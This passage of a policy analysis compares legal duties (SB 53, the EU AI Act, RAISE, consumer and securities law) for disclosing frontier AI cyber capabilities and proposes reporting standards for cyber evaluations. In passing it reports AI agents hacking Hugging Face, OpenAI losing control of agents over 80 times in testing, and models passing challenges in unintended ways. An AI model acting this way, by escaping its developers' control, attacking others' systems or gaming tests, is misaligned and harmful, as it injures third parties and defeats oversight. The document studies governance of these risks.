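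For models that only its own staff use, a large developer must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from that use. It must do so every three months or on another reasonable schedule that it gives the office in writing. The summaries are confidential and exempt from public-records requests. State officials may learn about a dangerous model before launch, though possibly months after the developer did. The law does not require them to warn the people who maintain vulnerable software.

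SB 53 also protects employees who assess or manage these risks if they tell the attorney general or a federal authority about a "specific and substantial danger" to the public. The protection applies whether or not the company has released the model.

### Cyberattacks with no human in charge

All these duties depend on how the law defines catastrophic risk. The California Legislature set the bar at a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also be doing one of three things:

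- giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carrying out a cyberattack, or an act that would be a serious crime such as murder or theft if a person did it, with "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision"
- evading the control of its developer or user.

The definition covers a model that helps a person with biological weapons, but it covers cyberattacks only when the model acts largely alone. It seems to exclude a criminal who gets a model to write an exploit and then directs the attack himself, however much damage he does. Yet much of what Anthropic and OpenAI warned about in 2026 was help for human attackers. The definition fits better when someone gives an agent a broad goal and leaves it to work, which is close to the second condition for OpenAI's Critical level.

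The duty to report incidents is also narrow. A developer has 15 days to tell the Office of Emergency Services about a "critical safety incident", or 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority if people are in imminent danger. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, but the attack appears to have caused no deaths or billion-dollar losses. It would therefore probably count only if the agents had deceived OpenAI to get around its controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, and in a way that showed materially greater catastrophic risk. So a developer might not have to report a large intrusion into another company's computers. *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI asked the state the following month to toughen the law, which it had originally opposed.

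### What a developer may withhold, and what it may not claim

A developer can remove material from its published documents to protect trade secrets, its own cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. Details of unpatched flaws would qualify. The developer must describe the kind of material it removed and explain why, as far as it safely can, and keep the full version for five years. This is more useful than removing material without notice, because readers can see that something is missing and the state may be able to obtain the full version later.

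SB 53 also prohibits frontier developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models or how they manage that risk. Large developers are also prohibited from making such statements about whether they follow their own frameworks. Statements made in good faith are exempt if they were reasonable in the circumstances.

The ban applies whether or not a model has been deployed, so it can cover a blog post or a reply to a reporter months before launch. A company could break it by inventing a catastrophic danger to attract attention, as well as by giving false reassurance. The ban probably doesn't cover most promotional claims in this field. For example, "far ahead of any other AI model" in the leaked Mythos draft compares abilities, and a court might not treat it as a statement about catastrophic risk. The ban also covers only statements, so a company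 that says nothing about an unreleased model does not obviously violate it.

Only the attorney general can sue under these provisions, and the maximum penalty is $1 million per violation. That is 0.2 per cent of annual revenue for a developer just big enough to count as large. The penalty clause covers only large developers, so a smaller developer that makes a misleading statement breaks the law but faces no fine under it.

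### The allegation about GPT-5.3-Codex

The Midas Project, a watchdog group, made an early public accusation under SB 53 within days of GPT-5.3-Codex's launch in February 2026. It claimed that OpenAI had broken its own Preparedness Framework (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*). The framework required safeguards against a High-risk model deceiving its operators or sabotaging safety work, and OpenAI did not appear to have put them in place.

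OpenAI replied that it was confident it had complied. It relied on its system card, where it had called the framework ambiguous and limited the extra safeguards to models with long-range autonomy. Its proxy tests and internal experts had not found such autonomy in GPT-5.3-Codex. The Midas Project answered that OpenAI could not prove this and should have clarified the rule before releasing the model. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, read the documents and wrote that the requirement "doesn't look ambiguous to me".

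SB 53 protects OpenAI less than the company's answer suggests. The law exempts misleading statements made in good faith, but it separately penalises a large developer that "fails to comply with its own frontier AI framework", with no good-faith exemption. If a court read the framework as the Midas Project did, OpenAI's honest misunderstanding might not be a defence, although it could reduce the fine. If the court found the wording unclear, OpenAI would have a good argument that it had followed a reasonable reading.

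The attorney general's office told Nolan it could not confirm or deny any investigation. No finding or penalty appears to have become public since, so the allegation remains unproven.

OpenAI was not sure that GPT-5.3-Codex was High, but labelling it High as a precaution activated safeguards that SB 53 may then have obliged the company to maintain. A company worried about penalties could respond by applying such labels less readily or by writing a framework that commits it to less. Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, considers the law's demands very low already, because a company can adopt any plan it likes as long as it follows the plan and is honest about it.

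In May OpenAI published a second document, the Frontier Governance Framework, which provides for a rating from one to three in each of four areas: cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control. In September the Midas Project also alleged that the system cards for GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra contained no such ratings, according to *OpenAI, acuzată că a încălcat de mai multe ori legea AI* (2026), published by the Romanian outlet Capital. OpenAI denied breaking the law. It said that the Preparedness Framework remained the basis of its approach and that the newer document explained how its practices matched regulatory requirements.

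This disagreement depends on which document is OpenAI's framework under SB 53. If it is the May document, the transparency reports should have summarised the assessments it calls for. A missing cyber rating matters little for Astra, which OpenAI had already publicly labelled Critical. The gap is more serious for loss of control, which, according to the Midas Project, the Preparedness Framework does not assess separately.

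### The European model report

Among general-purpose models, the EU AI Act, as adopted in 2024, regulates those with "systemic risk" most strictly. It presumes that a model has systemic risk if training it took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's figure. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching that level or learning that it will. Companies plan training runs in advance, so this notice can be due well before launch. But it mainly concerns the scale of training, and the developer may not yet know how good the model is at hacking.

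Developers of these models must test them, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, sets out one voluntary way to comply. Meta declined to sign it in 2025, and xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter. Companies that do not sign must still comply with the Act by other means.

In the Safety and Security chapter, signatories commit to assessing every model with systemic risk for "cyber offence", meaning help with large and sophisticated attacks. They record the results in a model report, which describes the model, the tests, the protections and any outside evaluations, and justifies the decision to release. They should give the report to the Commission's AI Office by the time the model goes on the European market. A signatory acting in good faith can take up to 15 more business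 days if it immediately provides an interim report.

The AI Office gets the full text unless national-security law requires redactions. The public gets a summary only if publication is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk. The developer can leave out commercially sensitive information and anything that would weaken its safeguards. European officials should therefore see more than Californian officials, who are entitled to summaries, but the European public may see less than the Californian public.

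Under the Act, a model reaches the market when the developer first supplies it for distribution or use in the course of business, even if free of charge. Free credits alone would not exempt an early-access programme if European companies were using the model for their own work. Research and testing are exempt before the model reaches the market. A developer could reasonably argue that a short trial by evaluators is testing, but would struggle to argue this about months of commercial use.

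Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine developers of general-purpose models up to 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself and require a developer to restrict or withdraw the model. It can also fine a company for giving incorrect or misleading information when it requests information. For a company with an annual turnover of $10 billion, the maximum fine would be $300 million, so the European penalty is a much stronger deterrent than California's.

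New York's RAISE Act, which applies from 1 January 2027, resembles California's SB 53 but gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident instead of 15 days. Repeat violations can cost up to $3 million.

### Consumer law and claims about danger

SB 53 and the EU AI Act were written for AI developers, who are also subject to older laws against deceiving customers. Some of this older law is settled. The US Federal Trade Commission can act against a claim that is likely to mislead reasonable customers about something that affects their decisions, even if the company did not intend to deceive. Half-truths can count as misleading, and so can leaving out a fact that customers need to understand a claim. Companies must also have evidence for factual claims when they make them. Vague praise, which lawyers call puffery, is usually allowed.

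"The most capable we've built to date" is close to puffery, but a benchmark score or a count of serious flaws is a factual claim. To defend its claim of "thousands" of high-severity flaws, Anthropic would have had to rely on the extrapolation it published the same day. Whether an exaggerated warning can count as deceptive advertising is an open question. A plaintiff would have to persuade a court that customers treated the danger as a reason to buy.

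California has gone furthest in applying general law to a developer's assurances. On 16 November 2026, the state sued OpenAI under public nuisance law and its Unfair Competition Law, which bans unlawful, unfair and fraudulent business practices. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI broke its own internal policies and misled the public by repeatedly saying that it monitored its models and tested them in secure environments. The complaint's first page does not cite SB 53 as a legal basis. SB 53 leaves a developer's duties under other laws in place, so the state did not have to choose between SB 53 and those laws.

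The complaint covers withheld information as well as false reassurance. OpenAI told the attorney general's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, and the state accuses it of refusing to give details of every incident. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) notes that these are OpenAI's own reports of lost control, not 80 confirmed cyberattacks.

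OpenAI disputes the state's account. Spokesperson Drew Pusateri said that the suit singled the company out for a problem every major laboratory had found, and that OpenAI had published detailed technical and independent reports (Associated Press, *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack*, 2026). Those reports are a fair answer to the charge of general secrecy, but not to the claim that OpenAI withheld particular incidents from investigators. As of mid-November, no court had ruled on the dispute.

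The state is seeking court orders, the return of profits and $2,500 from each defendant for every violation it proves. The maximum penalty for one violation of SB 53 is 400 times that amount, but penalties for misleading many customers could add up quickly, depending on how the court counts violations.

When his office served a subpoena on OpenAI, California Attorney General Rob Bonta said that developers are legally responsible for preventing cyberattacks during testing as well as after release (California Attorney General, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). If a court agrees, a company's public account of how safely it handles an unreleased model will carry legal risk.

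Florida's case relies more directly on concealment. In *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI*, the Florida Attorney General accuses OpenAI and Sam Altman of hiding serious risks of ChatGPT and suppressing internal safety warnings. The state seeks up to $10,000 per violation under its deceptive trade practices law, according to PPC Land (2026). The suit is about harm to ChatGPT's users, not hacking, but the theory that a company deceives customers by concealing the dangers of what it sells could also apply to cyber risk.

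These cases also give developers a reason to say less. Four advocacy groups sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX in November under the same Californian law. The Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) quotes the companies' own warnings at length and adds that they "are not wrong". The groups use the warnings as evidence that the companies knew of the danger and carried on. California makes similar use of OpenAI's warnings about AI-powered cyberattacks, which go back nearly a decade. A company's lawyers might conclude that a frank warning is risky, particularly if it describes a danger the company has not yet controlled. Unlike the state, the advocacy groups must show that they lost money or property to sue under this law.

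### What investors must hear

Anthropic has another reason to be careful, since it is preparing to sell shares to the public. According to the Irreplaceable Education Fund, Anthropic filed a second amendment on 10 November to its registration statement, the document US law requires before such a sale. The complaint quotes Anthropic as warning that the harm from a catastrophic AI incident might be too large for the whole insurance industry to cover.

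Investors can sue a company over a materially false or misleading registration statement without proving that it meant to deceive them. A fact is material if a reasonable investor would probably consider it important. Federal Rule 10b-5 applies to share sales more broadly, including those by private companies, but investors suing under it must show intent or recklessness. In 2024, the US Supreme Court ruled in *Macquarie v. Moab Partners* that a half-truth can violate the part of Rule 10b-5 that covers misleading statements, but pure silence does not.

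If a developer tells investors that its agents "could" escape from a test when they already have, investors may have a claim. The federal appeals court that covers California has let similar claims proceed against Google's parent company and Facebook, which had described data problems as possibilities after they had occurred.

Overstatement can break the same rules. If a company raised money by claiming a lead in hacking ability that its own tests did not support, investors could argue that the claim was material. Shares in security companies fell after the Mythos leak, which suggests that investors care about such claims, although these were not the developer's own shares. A sincere opinion or forecast is harder to challenge than a false test result.

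### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, executives from OpenAI, SpaceX, Meta, Anthropic, Nvidia and Google signed an accord with President Trump on "super intelligence", his preferred term for AI. CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models* describes it as a voluntary statement of principles that commits the companies to "robust internal controls". According to other press accounts, the accord also provides for an external auditor and a committee of each company's board.

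An outside auditor could check claims that the public cannot, such as whether a company followed its framework before releasing a model. But the auditor's findings would help defenders only if someone published them or acted on them. The accord has no legal force and provides no penalty. Still, if a company falsely told customers that it was following the accord, a regulator could arguably treat the claim as deceptive under the general rules on advertising.

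### The duties compared

| Duty | When | Audience | Maximum penalty | Does it cover a model not yet launched? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53: publish and follow a safety framework | Continuously; changes published within 30 days | Public | $1 million per violation | Yes, including internal use and theft of weights |
| SB 53: transparency report | Before or at deployment | Public | $1 million per violation | Not during internal use or evaluation; customer early access is arguable |
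| SB 53: summary of risks from internal use | Every three months, or another reasonable schedule | Office of Emergency Services, in confidence | $1 million per violation | Yes |
| SB 53: report critical safety incidents | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Office of Emergency Services, or another suitable authority in an emergency | $1 million per violation | Yes, but few kinds of incident qualify |
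| SB 53: no materially misleading statements | Any time | Anyone | $1 million per violation, large developers only | Yes |
| EU AI Act: notice of a model with systemic risk | Within two weeks of reaching the training level or learning that it will | European Commission | 3% of turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Yes |
| EU Code: model report | By market launch; up to 15 business days later with an interim report | AI Office; a summary for the public where necessary | The Code has none; the Act's fines apply to breaches of the Act | Not during internal testing; commercial early access may count |
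| RAISE Act, from 2027: report safety incidents | 72 hours | New York State | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations | Probably, as in California |
| California's Unfair Competition Law: no deceptive practices | Any time | Customers and the public | $2,500 per violation, plus court orders | California argues that it does; no ruling yet |
| US securities law: no material falsehoods or half-truths | When selling shares, and in other statements to investors | Investors | Damages and civil penalties; prison for wilful fraud | Yes, if the model matters to investors |
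| White House accord: internal controls and outside audit | No binding deadline | Company boards and auditors | None | Unclear |

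## Proposed standards for reporting cyber evaluations

California's law requires large developers to summarise their risk assessments but does not specify which details of a test the summary must include. Several groups of researchers have proposed standards that do. The most detailed standard covers chemical and biological tests, and no equivalent for cyber tests seems to exist yet.

### The 28 criteria in STREAM

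McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) set out in *STREAM (ChemBio)* what a developer should report about each test of a dangerous capability. They revised the standard after consulting 23 experts from governments, AI companies, universities and civil-society groups. A developer can use it as a checklist when writing a system card, and outsiders can use it to grade the finished card.

| Category | Criteria | What the report must explain |
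|---|---|---|
| Threat relevance | 3 | Which danger the test concerns, which scores would confirm or rule out the ability, and a sample task |
| Test construction and grading | 9 | How many tasks there were, and who or what marked the answers |
| Model elicitation | 3 | Which version the developer tested, with which safeguards, and how it drew out the model's best performance |
| Model performance | 3 | Scores, uncertainty, and results under other conditions |
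| Baseline performance | 5 | How people did on the same test, or why there is no human comparison |
| Results interpretation | 5 | What the developer concluded, what would have changed its mind, how long it had to decide, and who disagreed |

For each criterion, a report earns one point, half a point or nothing. For example, it must give a measure such as a confidence interval to earn half a point for uncertainty, and must also state how many times the developer ran the test to earn the full point. Graders score each test separately, although a report can cover the interpretation criteria once for all its tests. McCaslin and colleagues consider a report insufficient for independent scrutiny unless it fully satisfies every criterion.

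Graders count only what appears in the report itself. This rule would have mattered in 2026, when Anthropic split its account of Claude Mythos Preview across three documents. It would also stop a developer from meeting a criterion by citing the paper that introduced a benchmark.

STREAM measures only how well a developer reports its tests. A developer could run a poor test, describe it fully and get a perfect score. McCaslin and colleagues warn against using the score to judge whether a model is safe.

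The proposed standard starts with chemistry and biology because security agencies have long studied the misuse of chemical and biological agents, and because AI developers seemed to agree more about which abilities in these fields would be dangerous. The paper predicts that extending the standard to cybersecurity would be "relatively straightforward", which seems right for most of the criteria. A cyber report should also state in advance which scores would confirm or rule out a dangerous ability, which OpenAI's card for GPT-5.3-Codex did not do.

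### What a cyber version would need

Six of the 28 criteria deal with people or AI models marking written answers. Many cyber tests don't need a marker, because a program checks whether the model retrieved a hidden string or ran its own code. A cyber standard should instead require the developer to say whether anyone checked that the model's successes were genuine. OpenAI and Google both found models passing a challenge in a way the challenge's designers had not intended.

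Cyber results also depend heavily on conditions that vary from one test to the next.

| Detail to report | Why it matters: a case from 2026 |
|---|---|
| Tools, time and number of attempts | On ExploitGym, Mythos Preview had two hours per flaw, while GPT-6 Astra had no time limit on a revised version |
| Protections switched off in the target | The Firefox program that Mythos Preview attacked lacked the browser's sandbox |
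| The model's own safeguards | Astra completed 2.4% of one set of exploit tasks with ordinary access and 92% with Daybreak Blue |
| When the flaws became public | Astra recalled a published flaw from memory during ExploitBench |
| Active defenders | Nobody responded to the alarms on the cyber range The Last Ones |
| Human baseline | UK AISI estimated that a person would need about 20 hours for that range |
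| Cost per success | A typical successful run by Astra on the Zero Energy range cost $429 |

STREAM already covers tools, safeguards and human baselines. Its elicitation criteria require developers to list the tools they gave the model and any limits on time or computing. This is especially important for cyber evaluations because, according to the Frontier Model Forum, developers equip their models differently, which makes their results hard to compare.

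None of the 28 criteria directly addresses contamination. A cyber standard could require a separate score for flaws that became public after the model's training data cutoff. It should also require the developer to say whether anyone was defending the target.

Cost per success is the cost of one attempt divided by the success rate. If an attempt costs $50 and one in ten succeeds, each success costs $500 on average. A low success rate can therefore still be dangerous if attempts are cheap and the attacker can keep trying after failures.

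Human baselines are the hardest part of STREAM to apply to cyber evaluations. STREAM requires a developer to report how many people took the test, their qualifications, how long they had and which resources they could use. In one of its invented examples, experts earn $200 an hour. At that rate, ten experts on a 20-hour cyber range would cost $40,000. A developer that can't afford this can explain why and offer another comparison, such as an older model's score.

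The standard has a larger gap for one-off demonstrations, because McCaslin and colleagues wrote it for benchmarks. Some of the best evidence about Astra came from experts watching it break out of one browser and take over one operating system. A confidence interval is of little use for such demonstrations. Readers need to know how many targets the developer tried (including those where the model failed), which version of the software the model attacked, and how much help it had from people.

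### Guidance from industry and government

The Frontier Model Forum's February 2026 report is the closest thing to cyber-specific guidance. It says that developers often test a model before adding safeguards, after adding them, and again as close to release as possible, because late training can change what the model can do. It also advises developers to combine several kinds of evidence, but says that nobody yet knows which combination proves that a model has reached a threshold. Many thresholds use words such as "significant" or "meaningful" without defining them. The report is mainly about running tests, so a developer could follow its guidance and still publish very little.

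Government guidance is more general. CAISI has issued a draft on automated benchmarks for language models, according to ExecutiveGov. McCaslin and colleagues mention guidelines from UK AISI on drawing out a model's full ability. Both could improve a cyber test, but neither appears to be a standard for reporting one.

Some researchers want to collect information about evaluations automatically instead of asking developers to complete another form. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) combines existing records into a searchable system covering 5,816 models and about 102,000 results. The system flags missing test settings, shows whether the developer or an outsider reported a score, and warns when two scores may not be comparable.

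Their survey of those records suggests that reporting is poor well beyond cyber evaluations. For 96.5 per cent of combinations of model, benchmark and scoring method, at least one basic setting needed to repeat the test was missing. For 98.2 per cent of pairings of model and benchmark, only one party had reported a result. Where several organisations had reported the same measure, their scores differed by more than the researchers' 5 per cent threshold in about half the cases. Automatic collection can reveal these gaps, but it can't recover settings that developers never published.

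### One result in three wordings

The wording of a result matters. Suppose a developer tests its new model on 40 tasks, each requiring it to exploit a known flaw in real software. The new model solves 12, and its predecessor solved 2.

The marketing department writes: "Our new model is six times as capable at cybersecurity."

The policy department writes: "Our new model has significantly greater cyber capabilities, and we cannot rule out serious misuse."

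The testing team writes:

> We gave each model one six-hour attempt at each of 40 tasks, with the same tools. The new model succeeded on 12 (30 per cent, with a 95 per cent interval of 18 to 45), and its predecessor succeeded on 2 (5 per cent, interval 1 to 17). Ten of the flaws in these tasks became public after the new model's training data ended, and it exploited 2 of them. We switched off the model's safeguards for this test. With them on, it succeeded on 1 task. The target software had its normal protections, but nobody was defending it. Three professional testers had the same tools and time for ten tasks each, and succeeded in 14 of their 30 attempts. Computing cost $300 per success, down from $800. We decided beforehand that 20 successes would place the model at our High threshold and that 7 or fewer would rule it out. Since 12 is in between, we are treating the model as High. We did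 not test whether it can find new flaws or break into a defended network.

The arithmetic in the marketing line is correct, but a customer might conclude that the model will find six times as many bugs in the company's own code, even though the test did not involve finding bugs. The line also omits the model's failure on 28 of the 40 tasks.

The figure of six is fragile too, because it depends on the predecessor's two successes. With one success the ratio would have been twelve, and with three it would have been four. A standard approximation for the 95 per cent interval of a ratio, treating the two results as independent, is:

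6 × e^(±1.96 × √(1/12 − 1/40 + 1/2 − 1/40))

This gives a range of about 1.4 to 25. The intervals for the two success rates do not overlap, so the new model is very probably better, but the test can't establish how many times better. The improvement in cost per success is less than threefold.

The vague warning is also defensible, but it gives the customer nothing specific to act on. A cautious company might ban the model, while another might ignore the warning because it has read the same sentence about the last three models. Neither could tell whether the danger was phishing or attacks on unpatched software or whole networks.

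A customer who read the testing team's version would learn that someone who got past the safeguards could exploit a fair share of known flaws for a few hundred dollars each. The sensible response is to install patches faster. The customer would also learn that the test provides no evidence about defended networks and that skilled people still did better than the model.

Even this version would not satisfy STREAM. It has no sample task and doesn't explain how the developer recruited the professional testers. It also omits any disagreement within the company and any forecast of how the model might improve. Including all of this would take perhaps another page, a small addition to a system card of 200 pages or more.

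### What to publish, and when

Some of the evidence behind a cyber result would help attackers. McCaslin and colleagues let a developer leave sensitive details out of its public report without losing points if it shows them to an independent body, such as a government institute, and publishes a statement from that body. This rule and the usual practice for handling software flaws suggest dividing the evidence roughly as follows.

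| Audience and time | Suitable material |
|---|---|
| Everyone, at launch | Scores and intervals, test conditions, pass marks, results with and without safeguards, costs, and a sample task with dangerous details removed |
| Evaluators only, before launch | Unpatched flaws, working exploits, full records of the model's attempts, methods for defeating safeguards, and test tasks the developer wants to use again |
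| Everyone, later | Details of flaws once users have had time to install the patch, jailbreaks that no longer work, and retired test tasks |

Most of the information missing from the 2026 disclosures belongs in the first row. OpenAI could have published the pass marks for GPT-5.3-Codex without showing anyone how to attack a computer. Google could probably have reported how far Gemini 3 Pro got in each of the 13 realistic challenges.

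The software and prompts that draw out a model's best performance are harder to disclose safely, because if they raise its success rate from 5 to 30 per cent, they are themselves an attack tool. A developer could report that it used them, how long they took to build and how much they raised the score, but give them only to evaluators.

The cost of an AI-assisted attack is also sensitive, because a low figure may attract criminals who had not considered using a model. But defenders need to know when attacks become cheap, and criminals who use AI models already know what they pay. Publishing a rounded figure seems a reasonable compromise.

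A statement from an outside body is useful only if it identifies the body and what it examined. Google's remark that unnamed testers had reached similar conclusions about Gemini 3 Pro would not meet this standard. The statement should also specify which version of the model the testers had and how long they had it. A developer that withholds a document can publish a hash of it, as Anthropic did in April.

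*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations* (2025) notes that several developers already share many details with government institutes, but that testing before release is sometimes done under severe time pressure. A wider group of readers might notice mistakes that a hurried evaluator missed, which is a reason not to restrict too many details to official evaluators.

Developers can publish their rules for early access even when they keep the test details private. Aspen Digital compares such rules to the policies companies publish for receiving reports of software flaws, and argues that the rules should state who is eligible. Project Glasswing had no published conditions that an outsider could check.

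### Telling the government first

Launch-day reports come too late for defenders who need time to prepare. *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* (2024), by Joe O'Brien and five co-authors, proposes private reports to a coordinator before launch.

*An Early Warning System For AI-Powered Threats To National Security*, by Kraprayoon, O'Brien and Ee, proposes that Congress require developers of advanced models to report both threats and defensive abilities. The Bureau of Industry and Security, which administers US export controls, would receive the reports, sort them by urgency and distribute them.

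Cyber is a good field to try this in. According to an article in War on the Rocks, organisations already have better-developed ways of sharing information about cyber threats than about biological ones. A coordinator could use those channels instead of building new ones.

The US government has since set up a similar but weaker system. President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The order creates a voluntary process for developers to work with the government before releasing a model. The Federation of American Scientists' *From 3,700 Applicants We Announce the 2026 AI Safety Fellows* adds that the government will assess models' cyber abilities under a classified framework and work with industry to choose "trusted partners" for early access.

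This gives officials a chance to learn about a model early, as O'Brien and his co-authors wanted. But a developer can decline to take part, and secrecy makes it harder for outsiders to judge whether an assessment was sound. One of the fellowship projects the Federation describes would add independent assessment and publish the criteria for choosing the partners. EDUCAUSE's *President Trump Signs Executive Order on AI Innovation and Cybersecurity* reports that industry had resisted a longer review, arguing that it would slow product releases, but does not name the companies.

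Developers were already giving some private warnings. Anthropic told senior officials about Mythos Preview before its launch, and OpenAI told the administration about its plans to slow Astra's release. These arrangements do not require anyone to pass the warning on to people outside government. A classified assessment helps a maintainer of open-source software only if someone who has read it sends the maintainer a usable report about the flaw.

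Anthropic used Mythos Preview internally for at least six weeks before announcing it, according to IAPS's *Risk Reporting for Developers’ Internal AI Model Use*. IAPS, the policy institute that also published the 2024 proposal, has drafted a single format for reporting the risks of such internal use, intended to satisfy Californian, New York and European rules. A report in that format could give a government coordinator its first warning, if the developer sent it early enough.

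### Cost, box-ticking and tests that expire

Developers may object that their safety teams don't have time for detailed reporting. McCaslin and colleagues reply that a few sentences will satisfy many of the criteria, and that a careful tester already has most of the information required. They also provide a three-page template. Their reply is convincing for pass marks and test conditions, which take almost no time to write down, but less so for new human baselines.

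The objection is stronger for an early warning. When OpenAI announced that Astra might be Critical, it had run only a few days of tests and could not have addressed 28 criteria. A shorter form would be better suited to an early warning. It would cover the threshold in doubt, the version tested, one result alongside the previous model's, whether safeguards were on, and the tests still to come. The developer could publish the full report at launch.

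A checklist can also encourage companies to complete it without telling readers much. McCaslin and colleagues tried to prevent this by asking for specific facts, and they had five people grade two real reports to find wording the graders interpreted differently. That should reduce empty answers, but it can't reveal false ones. McCaslin and colleagues mention that Volkswagen manipulated its emissions tests. Someone outside the AI company still has to repeat some of the evaluations, or at least inspect the records.

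Readers also need a way to challenge published claims. *EvalCards* (Dhar, Sánchez Villegas and colleagues, 2025), a separate proposal from Evaluation Cards, recommends that each report name the team responsible for answering challenges and link to a form for submitting them. Developers would publish deadlines for their replies and correct the report when a challenger was right. This would have helped with Anthropic's count of "thousands" of serious flaws. Outsiders could question the count but had no agreed way to get it amended.

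Adoption may be the most serious problem. Reuel and colleagues note that developers have rarely adopted documentation that requires filling in new forms by hand. A company that follows a voluntary standard must also publish unflattering details that its rivals can leave out. Customers and regulators could change the incentive to omit these details by asking every developer for them.

Cyber tests go out of date quickly. Astra got a perfect score on ExploitBench within five months of Mythos Preview's launch. A reporting standard should last longer, because readers will need to know the time limit, tools and safeguards whichever test a developer uses. The Frontier Model Forum expects tests of safeguards to remain useful longer than tests of ability, though developers have to repeat them as attackers find new methods.

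Reports also go out of date. *Blueprints of Trust* (Sidhpurwala, Fox and colleagues, 2025) proposes a system card that developers keep updating after launch, with a numbered entry for each hazard they have fixed. STREAM's simpler remedy is to require a forecast of how the model's performance might improve over the next three to six months as people find better ways to use it. If anyone can download the model's weights, the forecast must also cover the next 12 to 24 months, because the developer can't withdraw the model.
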